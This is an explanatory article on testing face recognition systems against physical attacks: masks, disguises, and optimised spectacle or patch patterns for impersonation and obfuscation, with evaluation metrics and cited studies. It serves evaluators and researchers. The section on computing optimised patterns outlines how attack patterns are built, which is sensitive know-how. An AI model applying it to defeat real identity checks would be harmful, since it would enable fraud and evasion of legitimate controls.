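# Physical adversarial testing of face recognition: impersonation, obfuscation and repeatability

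## Face recognition, enrolment and the attack at the camera

Face recognition software recognises people by their faces. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, and border agencies to check travellers against their passports. Every such system makes some mistakes with honest users, and some people deliberately try to cause mistakes. They want the system either to take them for someone else (impersonation) or to fail to recognise them (obfuscation). They may wear a mask of another person's face, or spectacles with a printed pattern that causes recognition errors.

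Evaluators can stage attacks on a face recognition system before an organisation puts it into service. They enrol a chosen person, repeatedly show the camera masks, pictures, accessories or altered faces, and count how often the deception works. The count is of little use unless they know which part of the system failed, so this section describes the parts first.

### One face through the system

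When an employee starts work at an office with a camera at the door, the system enrols her by taking one or more pictures and storing a reference, the face data it will compare with the face of anyone who later claims to be her. The reference can be a picture or a template, which is a set of numbers extracted from a picture. *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022), the biometrics glossary of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, distinguishes the two. The reference may be stored in the door unit, on a smart card, on a local server or in the cloud, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general standard for measuring how well biometric systems work.

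The next morning she looks into the camera. This interaction is called a presentation, and the camera records it as an image. A face detector locates the face in the image, and an alignment step then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard places. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors. If the image is too poor to use, the system can discard it and request another.

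Presentation attack detection (PAD) comes around this point, though its place varies between products. It decides whether the camera is looking at an attack, using either the face image alone or additional sensors as well. People often call it liveness detection, but liveness detection is only one type of PAD, which looks for signs of a living person, such as a pulse or a response to a prompt. A check for life alone would let through a living attacker who wears make-up or patterned glasses.

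Next the system converts the aligned face into numbers. In current systems a deep neural network does this. Its developers train it so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists of numbers, even when the light, pose or expression differs, while pictures of two people produce dissimilar ones. The system compares the new list, the probe, with the reference and computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions: the closer the arrows point in the same direction, the higher the score. (Some systems compute a distance instead, and then a lower number means a closer likeness.)

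The last step is a decision. The operator has set a threshold, and the system compares the score with it. If *s* is the similarity score and *τ* the threshold, the door opens when two conditions hold together:

PAD classifies the presentation as bona fide, and *s* ≥ *τ*.

"Bona fide" here means made in good faith, in the way the system's policy intends. A match is the system's decision that the probe and the reference come from the same person. A pair that truly comes from one person is "mated", whatever the system decides, and somebody has to know from outside the system whether a pair is mated.

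### One claimed identity, or a whole gallery

The employee at the door claimed an identity, perhaps by holding up a badge, and the system checked the claim against one person's reference. This is verification, or one-to-one comparison. In identification, the system has no claimed identity to check, so it searches a gallery of many enrolled people and returns the best candidates, or none. Police searches and watchlists work this way, and so do some doors that recognise staff without a badge.

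A comparison can produce a false match, in which the system matches two different people, or a false non-match, in which it fails to match two samples of the same person. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also more rightful users. Greg Fiumara, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* that a reasonable setting for a phone might let in a random stranger once in 10,000 tries and refuse the owner once in 100,000. Face recognition kiosks at a US airport repeatedly rejected Fiumara on his return from a trip, until he found one in a corner that shielded his shaved head from reflected light.

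In a gallery search the same threshold behaves quite differently. Suppose that the system compares the probe separately with each of *N* references, and that each comparison with a stranger has the same probability, FMR, of producing a false match. NIST gives the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one wrong person:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*, or roughly *N* × FMR when FMR is far below 1/*N*.

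With the phone's rate of 1 in 10,000, a gallery of 100 people produces a false alarm in about 1% of such searches, and a gallery of 1,000 in about 9.5%. At 10,000 people the figure is 63%, and the shortcut no longer works because it would give 100%. Operators of large galleries therefore set stricter thresholds. A substantial minority of search algorithms do not make separate comparisons, and for those, testers can measure the rate only by running actual searches.

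A phone and a watchlist system can use the same face recognition model with different thresholds. A mask that scores just high enough for one threshold may fall short of the other, so an attack result is hard to interpret without the threshold and the mode of use.

The false match rate measures how often a system wrongly matches different people who are not trying to look like anyone else, so it does not measure security against impostors. Testers used to call these comparisons "impostor trials", but ISO/IEC now discourage the term because such trials do not accurately model how a system behaves with real impostors. The general performance standard also excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A door that admits one random stranger in 10,000 may still open most of the time for someone wearing a good mask, and only a test with masks can measure how often it does.

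### The attack at the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing and reporting part of *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines the terms for such a test. A presentation attack is a presentation to the capture equipment with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system. It can be a single attempt or a transaction of several attempts, and testers have to report which they count. If a door allows three tries and a mask succeeds on the third, the result is one success in three attempts, or one success in one transaction.

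The definition depends on what the person intends, which PAD "cannot infer", according to the vocabulary. An actor who comes to work in stage make-up and an intruder who wears the same make-up to avoid recognition may give the system identical images. This causes no trouble in a test, because the evaluators arranged each presentation and know which ones were attacks, but that information isn't available when the system is in service.

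The object or altered face that the attacker presents is the attack instrument (in full, "presentation attack instrument", or PAI). Masks, photographs and screens all qualify, and so does the attacker's own face after deliberate alteration. ISO/IEC 30107-3 groups instruments in two ways:

- A **species** is a class of instruments made by the same method from different people's faces.
- A **series** is a class of instruments made by the same method from the same person's face.

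If a laboratory makes silicone masks of ten people by a single process, the masks are ten instruments of one species. Five copies of one person's mask form a series. The standard's own examples are fake fingerprints, where the ridge pattern corresponds to the face.

The grouping matters because instruments of one species do not all succeed equally often, since both their production and the faces they copy vary. Within a series, the source face stays the same, so differences come from manufacture and from the way someone holds or wears the object. A test across several faces gives better evidence that the method works in general, but its results also depend on how easy each person is to copy. When an evaluator reports testing twenty masks, readers also need to know how many faces the masks were made from.

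ISO/IEC 30107-1, the framework part of the standard, identifies several points at which someone could attack a biometric system but covers only the first, the presentation attack, in which a person presents something to a sensor that is working properly. An attacker can also bypass the camera. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification, describes injection as replacing the captured sample with another one before feature extraction. For example, an attacker who plays a prepared video on a screen held in front of a phone is making a presentation attack, while one who feeds the same video into a banking app in place of the phone's camera stream is making an injection attack. The two attacks test different defences even if the pictures are identical, because the injected video has to get into the data path but avoids the glare, blur and visible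 screen edges that the camera would pick up.

A good result against masks and screens therefore doesn't show that a system resists injection. Separate tests for injection are recent. The laboratory iBeta began offering them in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), which also says an international standard is planned for 2027. Two other attacks also fall outside the definition of a presentation attack. One is submitting a blended picture of two people at enrolment, which ISO/IEC 30107-1 excludes. The other is disturbing the camera's electronics, the subject of *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026).

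### Replicas and optimised patterns

The standard's definitions do not distinguish replicas from the other things people show to a camera. A replica, such as a photograph, a video or a realistic mask, copies a face. When it works, it does so because the camera records something that resembles the enrolled person, and it might well fool a human guard too.

A pattern optimised against a recognition model exploits the way that particular model turns pixels into numbers. A computer adjusts the colours of a printed area, such as a spectacle frame or a sticker, to push the model's similarity score in the direction the attacker wants. A human observer need not see any resemblance between the wearer and the person being impersonated.

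That makes its success depend more on the details of the system. An attacker without access to the real model must rely on what Kilany and Mahfouz call transferability, the ability of an altered image to affect models other than those used to create it. The steps before the model can also matter. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) measures how the choice of face detector and the method for shrinking the image change the performance of optimised images. Much of this research adds faint noise directly to an image file, so nothing is presented to the camera. A physical pattern has to survive printing and recapture, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) names the natural variability of image capture as a weakness of stickers and glasses.

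The two kinds can also combine. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes face-shaped surfaces with optimised textures, meant to fool the recognition model and get past the system's defences at the same time. This case is more demanding for a tester because the door in the example opens only if the attack does both.

The division between replicas and patterns reflects the work of two groups of researchers who arrived at much the same test from different starting points. Biometric engineers began with fake biometric traits, and they speak of spoofing, impostors, concealers and attack instruments. *Presentation Attack Detection* (2020), a talk by Busch, the convenor of an ISO/IEC working group on biometrics, covers examples from a false fingerprint in a 1971 James Bond film, through real prints lifted from glass in 1999, to custom silicone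 face masks in 2018. Machine learning researchers began by asking how an adversary could change an input to make a model err, and they speak of adversarial examples, evasion and dodging. *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces their work back to before deep learning. *Adversarial biometric recognition*, by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, reviewed the security of biometric systems in the second group's terms, and its applications included a more effective face spoof. Sharif and colleagues then extended the machine learning approach from digital images to physical objects worn in front of a camera, using optimised spectacle frames. *Face De-Identification* (2026) treats their work as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition. The two vocabularies now overlap, but usage still varies. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) lists glasses with adversarial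 patterns among presentation attacks, while Kilany and Mahfouz put eyeglasses under "spoof attacks" and keep "adversarial" for imperceptible noise.

### Three meanings of "target"

The most confusing term is "target", which often means the person the attacker imitates. Busch uses the term "target reference", and the term in ISO/IEC 30107-3 is "targeted reference identifier", the database pointer to that person's record. In machine learning, a "targeted" attack is likewise meant to produce a particular wrong answer, which in face recognition is a particular wrong person.

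"Target" can also mean the system. Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, calls the product under examination the "target of evaluation", and machine learning papers refer to the "target model". The third sense comes from the test bench, where a target is an object placed in front of a camera. Visa's *3D Adversarial Face Targets* (2022) uses the word this way for 3D-printed faces with optimised textures, made to test a recognition system.

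The entry "target rejected" in a laboratory notebook could thus mean that the door stayed shut for a printed head, that the enrolled employee could not get into her office, or that the client's product failed its evaluation. From here on, the *target identity* is the enrolled person whom an impersonation attack tries to match. The *item under test* is the system, meaning an exact combination of hardware, software version and settings. ISO/IEC 30107-3 treats this term as equivalent to "target of evaluation". The *attack instrument* is the thing shown to the camera.

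## Impersonation and obfuscation

A person who wears a mask of an employee's face to get through her office door is attempting impersonation, which succeeds if the system matches the wearer to the employee's photo. Wearing the same mask past a police camera to avoid being recognized is obfuscation, which succeeds if the system fails to match the wearer to their own photo. Testers have to decide which of these comparisons they are measuring before they can count successes.

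### The two success conditions

Write *s*(*x*, *r*) for the similarity score of a presented face *x* against a reference *r*, with *τ* still the threshold. Call the target identity's reference *T* and the attacker's own reference *A*. At the comparison step:

- **Impersonation** succeeds when *s*(*x*, *T*) ≥ *τ*.
- **Obfuscation** succeeds when *s*(*x*, *A*) < *τ*.

Impersonation is judged against the target's reference, and obfuscation against the attacker's own. An impersonator therefore doesn't need a reference in the system, but someone trying to avoid recognition does, because the system couldn't otherwise recognize them. Honest users also sometimes score below the threshold, so a raw count of obfuscation successes includes some that the attack instrument did not cause.

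To get through a real door, the impersonator must also get past PAD. The PAD result needed for an obfuscation to succeed varies with the situation, and some of the hard cases below depend on it.

Not every researcher uses a threshold. Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing recognition models against optimised patterns, set out each aim for two kinds of system. A closed-set system picks its answer from the people on whom its developers trained it, so obfuscation means any wrong name and impersonation means one chosen wrong name. An open-set system compares two pictures and applies a threshold, which they set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people gives a false match. The rule seems to matter a good deal. Spectacle-frame patterns that they prepared without knowledge of the model hid people from a closed-set version of FaceNet in 13% of cases and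 from an open-set version in 54%. With faint noise over the whole image the order reversed, at 83% and 55%. (The two tests also used different photographs, so the rule can't take all the credit, and the patterns were digital additions to image files.)

A third rule compares scores with each other. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) treats a printed patch as successful when unrelated faces score higher than the wearer's true identity. If the wearer scores 0.55 against her own reference and 0.60 against a stranger's, the patch succeeds by this rule, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.50 would still recognise her.

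### Three vocabularies

NIST's large test of PAD software has separate tasks for impersonation, such as gaining fraudulent access to a bank account, and "evasion", such as entering a casino unrecognised (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The standards and the machine learning literature use other names for the same pair.

| Tradition | To match someone else | To avoid matching oneself |
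|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | impostor attack | concealer attack |
| Ngan and colleagues at NIST | impersonation | evasion |
| Machine learning | impersonation, targeted attack | dodging, untargeted or non-targeted attack |

The columns are only approximate. "Evasion" is the term most likely to mislead, because machine learning researchers often use it for any attack on a trained model, and Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* uses it for both aims. "Dodging" also varies in meaning. *Phantom* (2026) uses it for being classified either as an unknown person or as the wrong one, whereas Tong and colleagues describe it as being mistaken for another arbitrary face, which leaves out "unknown".

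Privacy research reverses the usual roles of attacker and defender. Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, add digital make-up to photographs so that unauthorised face recognition will fail on them. They call whoever runs the recognition software the "attacker" and the person with the altered face the "defender".

### Cases that strain the definitions

Sometimes an attack instrument covers so much of the face that the software detects no face. There is then no score, so neither inequality applies. An impersonator has failed, but a wanted person trying to pass a watchlist camera has succeeded. Ngan and colleagues treat each failure to process an image as a detected attack, with the highest possible suspicion score. This is sensible where a failure leads to a second attempt or a check by a guard. It would be misleading for a camera over a crowd, where a missed face triggers no response. Testers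 therefore need to log missing faces as a separate outcome and decide from the intended use whether the attack succeeded.

The system may also match the attacker to someone the attacker did not intend to impersonate. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a reflection in glass to lay one person's picture over another's, with both pictures shown on screens, and filmed the result. They ran 8,482 frames from 100 such videos through five recognition models. At a false match rate of 5%, ArcFace, a widely used model, accepted 32.75% of the frames as someone other than the original person. It matched 6.73% of frames to the person in the reflection and 25.34% to someone who appeared in neither picture. At a false match rate of 1%, the total fell to 13.67%, and no frames matched the person in the reflection.

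Whether the last result counts as a 13% success rate or as zero depends on how the system controls entry. If visitors must claim an identity, an attacker who claims the target's is refused, but if the door opens to anyone the system finds in its gallery, the attacker gets in under a stranger's name. ISO/IEC allow both interpretations. In identification, a tester may count either the return of the intended identifier or the return of any identifier, depending on the use. An obfuscation attack normally succeeds if the system matches the attacker only to someone else.

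I would not put all of those third-person matches down to the reflection, though.

By the gallery formula in the previous section, a threshold this loose would falsely match more than 99% of strangers to at least one of 98 uninvolved people. At the stricter setting, the figure would be about 63%. But two of the five models produced no third-person matches.

Some attackers do not choose a specific target. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) concerns "MasterFaces", face images designed so that a small set of them matches as many enrolled people as possible. Impersonation then succeeds when *s*(*x*, *r*) ≥ *τ* for at least one reference *r* in the gallery. The fair baseline is what random strangers would achieve in the same number of tries.

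A different difficulty comes from a note in ISO/IEC 30107-3 about a person whom someone compels to unlock a device, and who wants the device to refuse. For this person, either way of failing will do:

*s*(*x*, *A*) < *τ*, or PAD classifies the presentation as an attack.

A correct PAD alarm helps a concealer, whose aim is to avoid being matched. The standard's rate for concealers in verification counts every rejection, whatever the cause, so a phone with excellent PAD will show a high rate of successful concealment. Treating that rate as a weakness would penalise the phone for detecting attacks.

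Someone who already has a driving licence may apply for another under a false name. Ngan and colleagues list this kind of second enrolment among the aims of evasion. If the licensing office searches its gallery for duplicates, the new picture must score below the threshold against the applicant's old reference. It must also be good enough to enrol, and pass PAD if the office uses it, so the applicant can't just hide their face from the detector. Once the office accepts the picture, the applicant has two references, and "one's own reference" in the definition has to mean the old one. On later visits the applicant must match the new reference and, if the office still searches for duplicates, not match the old one. This isn't impersonation, because no other person is involved, but the applicant must match a particular reference, as an impersonator must.

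The casino case is the opposite of the phone case. If a barred gambler comes in with an altered face and PAD raises an alarm, a guard walks over and the gambler has lost, even though the system returned no name. A match to some other barred person would also bring the guard. ISO/IEC acknowledge part of this, noting that on a block-list the concealer may want the system to return no identifiers at all, to avoid a human operator's attention. The gambler's full condition is stricter, requiring both no PAD alarm and *s*(*x*, *r*) < *τ* for every reference *r* on the list. As worded, the standard's rate for concealers in identification would count the alarm as a success for the gambler, because the system returned no identifier. A test of a staffed watchlist therefore has to record alarms separately.

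### Is a successful impersonation also an obfuscation?

NIST reused its impersonation attacks in the evasion test. Ngan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a successful impersonation "would also constitute evasion", and that a person trying to look like someone else is also trying not to look like themselves.

The argument from success has four steps:

1. The attacker and the target identity are different people.
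2. The impersonation succeeds, so the system takes the attacker for the target.
3. A system that takes a face for one person does not also take it for another.
4. Therefore the system does not recognise the attacker, and obfuscation has succeeded.

Steps 1 and 2 only define a successful impersonation, so the argument depends on step 3. That step holds for any system that returns a single name, such as a closed-set system or one that reports only the best match. It fails if the system compares each reference's score with a threshold, because a high score against *T* does not limit the score against *A*.

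A single vector can match two people even when their references are very different. If the two reference vectors are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0. A vector halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores about 0.71 against both, well above a threshold *τ* of 0.4. More generally, a vector that matches both references exists whenever cos(*θ*/2) ≥ *τ*, where *θ* is the angle between them. This doesn't guarantee that a real picture can produce such a vector, but blended passport photographs exploit this possibility.

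In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for impersonation images that match both the target and the original person, which they call multi-identity samples. They used seven existing methods that alter an image file slightly until one recognition model matches it to the target, and measured how often the altered images also stopped matching the original person. On the model used to make the images (the "white-box" setting), between 48.5% and 99.8% stopped matching the original person, depending on the method, the model and the photo collection. On models the method had no access to (the "black-box" setting), between 0% and 18.2% did.

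In one of these series, an average of 25.6% of the images impersonated the target in the black-box setting, while only 2.2% dodged one unfamiliar model and 18.2% dodged the other. These are shares of all images, not of the successful impersonations, so they are hard to compare directly. If the 25.6% is the average over the same two models, the corresponding average dodging rate is 10.2%. In that case, at least 60% of the successful impersonations left the original person recognisable, even if every image that dodged had also impersonated.

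Zhou and colleagues explain the gap by the different requirements of the two aims. Impersonation requires an image to enter the region that the model assigns to the target, while dodging requires it to leave the region assigned to the original person. An image optimised on one model tends to end up close to the target's border. Another model's borders lie elsewhere, so on that model the image may enter the first region without leaving the second. Optimising for both aims at once made them conflict. The method that Zhou and colleagues designed to ease this conflict raised dodging in the same series to 5.4% and 32.5%, with impersonation almost unchanged at 26.3%.

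Kwon and Zhang found something similar with digital make-up. One earlier method, Clip2Protect, comes in a version for each aim. Across four recognition models and two photo collections, the impersonating version defeated verification of the original person in 18.9% of cases and the dodging version in 34.3%. Unaltered photographs already failed in 12.4%, so the impersonating version added only about six percentage points. (Their printed formula for this rate has the inequality the wrong way round, counting scores *above* the threshold as successes. The low rate for unaltered photographs makes sense only if the calculation used the correct direction.)

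Impersonation may not hide someone whose face still matches their own identity as well as the target's. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that an investigator who checks the two most similar identities, instead of only the best match, may still find the original person.

All of this evidence comes from image files. In the optical test by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, by contrast, successful impersonation almost always brought obfuscation with it. At the looser threshold, no model matched more than 0.39% of frames to both people in the mixture, compared with up to 29.5% for digitally blended pictures. With ArcFace, 6.73% of frames matched the reflected person and only 0.04% matched both. Successful impersonation of a threshold system can therefore be a sign of obfuscation, but it isn't proof. If the person presenting the instrument is enrolled, testers can easily check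 by logging two scores for each presentation, one against *T* and one against *A*.

The argument from effort seems weaker. A thief who holds the owner's photograph up to a stolen phone has no face reference stored on it, and so no reason to care whether it would recognise the thief's own face. ISO/IEC note that an attacker "might be both" an impostor and a concealer, which treats these as two roles that one person can combine. *Adversarial Camouflage* still makes the assumption, describing impersonation as dodging with the further aim of being taken for a specific individual.

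None of this weakens NIST's test much, because it measured whether PAD software could detect an attack in an image and did not compare images with references. A silicone mask is an attack whatever its wearer's aim, so it was reasonable to use the same 207 mask images in both tasks. However, the test cannot show that those masks would have hidden anyone from a recognition system.

### Which aim is harder

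Impersonation is usually considered harder than obfuscation. Cohen and Sharif give the standard reason, that a targeted attack imposes more constraints. This holds in a system that always names exactly one of *N* enrolled people, because impersonation requires one particular wrong name, while obfuscation accepts any of the *N* − 1 wrong names. Every successful impersonation is therefore also a successful obfuscation.

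Near-infrared cameras are common in face login because they work in the dark, and some researchers had thought they would also be harder to fool. To test near-infrared systems, Cohen and Sharif enrolled three people in a public collection of 358 faces and made printed spectacle frames for them, using full knowledge of each recognition model. For each of six models, each person wore one pair meant for dodging and another meant for impersonating a randomly chosen target. The researchers took ten images per pair, all in one dark room. The system always returned the enrolled person with the highest score, as it had no threshold and no option to return "unknown".

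Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of the images (177 of 180) and impersonation in 77.77% (140 of 180). The researchers had retrained one of the models to resist adversarial patterns, and on that model dodging succeeded in 96.66% of images and impersonation in 36.66%. Without that model, the overall impersonation rate rises to 86%.

The order of the two aims is clear, but the individual percentages are unreliable. The 36.66% on the defended model averages three wearers, who succeeded in ten, one and none of their ten images. Across all 18 combinations of wearer, target and model, impersonation worked in at least seven of the ten images in 14 cases and in at most three in the other four. Ten images of one person in one pair of spectacles are not ten independent trials. The small sample also obscures the effect of gallery size. With altered image files, impersonation was easier among ten enrolled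 people (98.78%) than in the full gallery (91.01%), as expected. With real spectacles the rates were 76.66% and 96.66%, the reverse of the expected order, probably because three wearers with random targets are too few to show the effect.

Spectacles made for one model worked much less well against another. Dodging succeeded in at most 63.33% of images and impersonation in at most 36.66%, and several combinations of models gave no successes. The models are no longer current, so the study is more useful as an early demonstration than as a guide to today's products.

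Once a system uses a threshold, the argument from constraints no longer settles whether impersonation or obfuscation is harder. Suppose an attacker scores 0.80 against her own reference and 0.10 against the target's. At a threshold of 0.30, she must gain 0.20 to impersonate the target or lose more than 0.50 to avoid being recognised. At a threshold of 0.60, she must gain 0.50 or lose more than 0.20. Raising and lowering a score by the same amount may not be equally hard, but raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and obfuscation easier. Impersonation is also easier if the attacker already resembles the target or is willing to match any one of a thousand enrolled people.

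In black-box tests by Zhou and colleagues, impersonation had a success rate of 25.6% and dodging a much lower one, although dodging usually succeeds more often. The comparison is not fair because the methods had optimised the images only for impersonation.

Repetition may matter more than any of this. An impersonator at an unattended door can try many times and needs to succeed only once, while a person hiding from a video camera has to succeed in every frame. If impersonation worked in 10% of frames and obfuscation in 95%, and frames were independent, then over 20 frames the impersonator would have an 88% chance of getting in and the other person a 36% chance of staying hidden. Real frames are far from independent. In the test by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, one model, buffalo_l, accepted 9.3% of frames as the reflected person, but those frames came from only 27 of the 100 videos. With about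 85 frames per video, nearly every video would have had at least one accepted frame if frames were independent.

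## The objects and patterns presented to the camera

A laboratory testing the office door can show the camera replicas, optimised patterns or ordinary disguises such as a hat and scarf, which hide features the system needs. These instruments have to get past different parts of the system, so good results against one are weak evidence of how the system will handle the others.

| Instrument | What it relies on | What it has to defeat | Usual aim |
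|---|---|---|---|
| Replica (print, screen, mask) | Likeness to a real person | PAD | Impersonation |
| Ordinary disguise (hat, scarf, wig, everyday make-up) | Hidden or changed features | The comparison, sometimes the face detector | Obfuscation |
| Optimised pattern (spectacles, patch, face paint, projected light) | The way a model converts a face into numbers | The comparison, and PAD if an alarm would stop the attacker | Either |

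*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacks in 40 papers by material, into disguises, infrared light and visible illumination. This grouping suits a survey that covers only optimised patterns, but a tester also has to deal with plain sunglasses, which have little in common with optimised spectacles except how they are worn.

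### Replicas and ordinary disguise

A good replica gets a high similarity score because it looks like the target identity, so presentation attack detection (PAD) is the main obstacle to the attack. The Idiap Research Institute has a collection of recordings of people wearing custom silicone masks. According to *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), a special-effects company made the masks from the faces of six of the 14 participants, and different people then wore them.

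New materials matter because PAD software may not have been trained on them. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) used one model of phone to photograph nylon masks on people and on mannequins. With 100 subjects, they collected 51,281 attack samples and 3,760 bona fide samples, and tested five PAD methods on them.

Before concluding that presentation attack detection (PAD) caused a refusal, a tester should compare the mask with the target's reference while PAD is off. If the mask scores below the match threshold, the system would have refused it without PAD. Someone who only wants to avoid being recognized can wear a mask of anybody, so its likeness to a particular person doesn't matter.

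Ordinary disguise includes accessories and anything else that covers part of the face. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* also counts "non-conformant presentations of authentic faces" among presentation attacks, which would cover a grimace or a turned head. Disguise mainly serves obfuscation, because hiding features lowers the match score against the wearer's own reference image but there is no reason for it to raise the score against a chosen stranger's. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is of limited help against disguise, since a person wearing a scarf presents no fake face to detect.

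The effect of a plain covering depends heavily on the model. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* includes two controls, both applied to image files. A rectangle without an optimised pattern, placed on the forehead, defeated verification in 2.3% of cases with ArcFace, 15.9% with FaceNet and 29.4% with SphereFace, another recognition model. A piece of somebody else's forehead raised the figures to 5.7%, 68.2% and 58.1%. The optimised patch in the same test reached 80.7%, 86.4% and 98.9%. Nearly all of the effect with ArcFace therefore came from the optimisation, while with FaceNet a piece of another person's forehead was enough to produce most of it. Without such controls, a tester can attribute to the pattern an effect that any covering would have had.

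### Computing an optimised pattern

Take a pattern *p*, a picture *x* of the person who will wear it, and a set of conditions *t*, such as the angle of the head, the light and the errors of the printer. Let *g*(*x*, *p*, *t*) be the picture that the camera would record. With *s*, *T* and *A* as before (the similarity score, the target's reference and the attacker's own), the two aims become:

- **Impersonation:** choose *p* to maximise E[*s*(*g*(*x*, *p*, *t*), *T*)] − *λR*(*p*).
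- **Obfuscation:** choose *p* to minimise E[*s*(*g*(*x*, *p*, *t*), *A*)] + *λR*(*p*).

E is the average over many pictures of the wearer and many conditions. The penalty *R*(*p*) grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce, or when it changes too abruptly for a camera to record. The factor *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

A computer starts with a plain or random pattern and simulates how it would look on the face. It then works out which small changes would move the average score in the desired direction, makes them, and repeats. This is easiest with full access to the model, because the computer can calculate the effect of every small change. Researchers without that access can try changes one at a time and check the score, or optimise against models they have and hope the result transfers to the target model.

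The averaging makes the pattern usable outside the computer. A pattern optimised for a single photograph can depend on details that vanish when the wearer turns slightly. Wang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, "expectation over transformation", in which the simulation varies rotation, scale, viewpoint and lighting. This prepares the pattern for the conditions that the researchers simulated.

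The objective contains no threshold, so a higher average score does not always mean more successful impersonations. Suppose one pattern scores 0.50 in office light and 0.10 in daylight, while another scores 0.28 in both. The first has the higher average (0.30), but at a threshold of 0.27 it works only in office light, while the second works in both conditions. The objective also contains no term for PAD, so a PAD model may still flag a high-scoring pattern as printed paper.

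Optimisation also complicates the standard's grouping into species and series. For a silicone mask, an evaluator need only record the method and the face it copies. A pair of optimised spectacles may depend on the wearer, the target identity and the recognition model used in the calculation, and changing any of these produces a different instrument. For patterns meant to work on every wearer, the optimisation averages over many people's faces to produce a single design. An evaluator who reports "ten pairs of adversarial glasses" should therefore say which of the wearer, target and model varied.

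Projected light works on the same principle as a printed object. *Face De-Identification* covers three methods that use light. ALPA projects a pattern and uses a camera to correct its position and colour. ProjAttacker also models how skin and room light change the projection. Agile shines an invisible infrared laser directly into the camera's sensor, so it seems closer to electromagnetic interference than to a presentation attack.

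### Printed spectacles in 2016

Before 2016, designers had used hand-designed make-up and light-emitting glasses to hide faces from detection software, but anyone nearby would have noticed the disguise. Photographs and 3D-printed masks could already impersonate people, though liveness detection stopped most of them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted an attack that a bystander would take for ordinary eyewear, so in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) they printed optimised patterns and fixed them to spectacle frames.

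The first three authors wore the spectacles. The researchers had trained two recognition models, one to recognize ten people and the other 143, with all three wearers included in both groups. They had full access to both models and used no presentation attack detection (PAD). They photographed the wearers with one camera in a room without outside windows. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression and moved slightly between shots. Each wearer had five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. One session was without the frames, to compute the patterns, and the other four covered each combination of model and aim (impersonation or obfuscation).

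The basic rule was to choose the most probable person. Sharif and colleagues then scored the impersonation attempts again with a threshold, which makes impersonation harder.

| Model | Wearer | Obfuscation | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First author | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
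| 143 people | First author | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Obfuscation worked almost everywhere, while impersonation depended on who was imitating whom. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of one in six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. But both of the pairs with that rate dropped to zero once the threshold applied, and more attempts would not obviously have helped. (The second author's 88% and 75% against the smaller model cannot both be shares of the same 30 to 50 photographs, because no whole numbers in that range give both.)

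The first author's 80% success rate for obfuscation against the smaller model comes from larger frames that the researchers made after his original ones failed in every photograph. His impersonation against that model also required larger frames. He was the only person in the model's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. Improving frames that don't work is reasonable in exploratory research, but an evaluator who did so would have to report both versions, since otherwise the success rate would describe only the frames that were kept.

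Three people, each with one random target per model, are far too few to estimate how often such spectacles work in general. The experiment did show that a printed pattern covering a small part of the face, when captured by a camera, could change the identity a model assigned to the wearer. The same paper's tests against a commercial online service and a face detector used only digitally altered images.

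### From the image file to the camera

Sharif and colleagues also investigated why patterns in image files tend not to survive printing. They used an existing model that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. When the computer could alter the whole face in image files, it fooled the model every time with changes averaging 1.7 units per pixel. Printing such a pattern and scanning it back introduced an average error of 22.9 units, more than 13 times the average change. This is why physical patterns use strong colours in a limited area.

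Wang and colleagues describe two stages at which a pattern loses fidelity. The first is when a printer or projector reproduces the pattern physically, where the loss depends on the device's resolution and on the paper or other surface. The second is when a camera turns the result back into pixels, where the loss depends on the camera's resolution and on the light, angle and distance.

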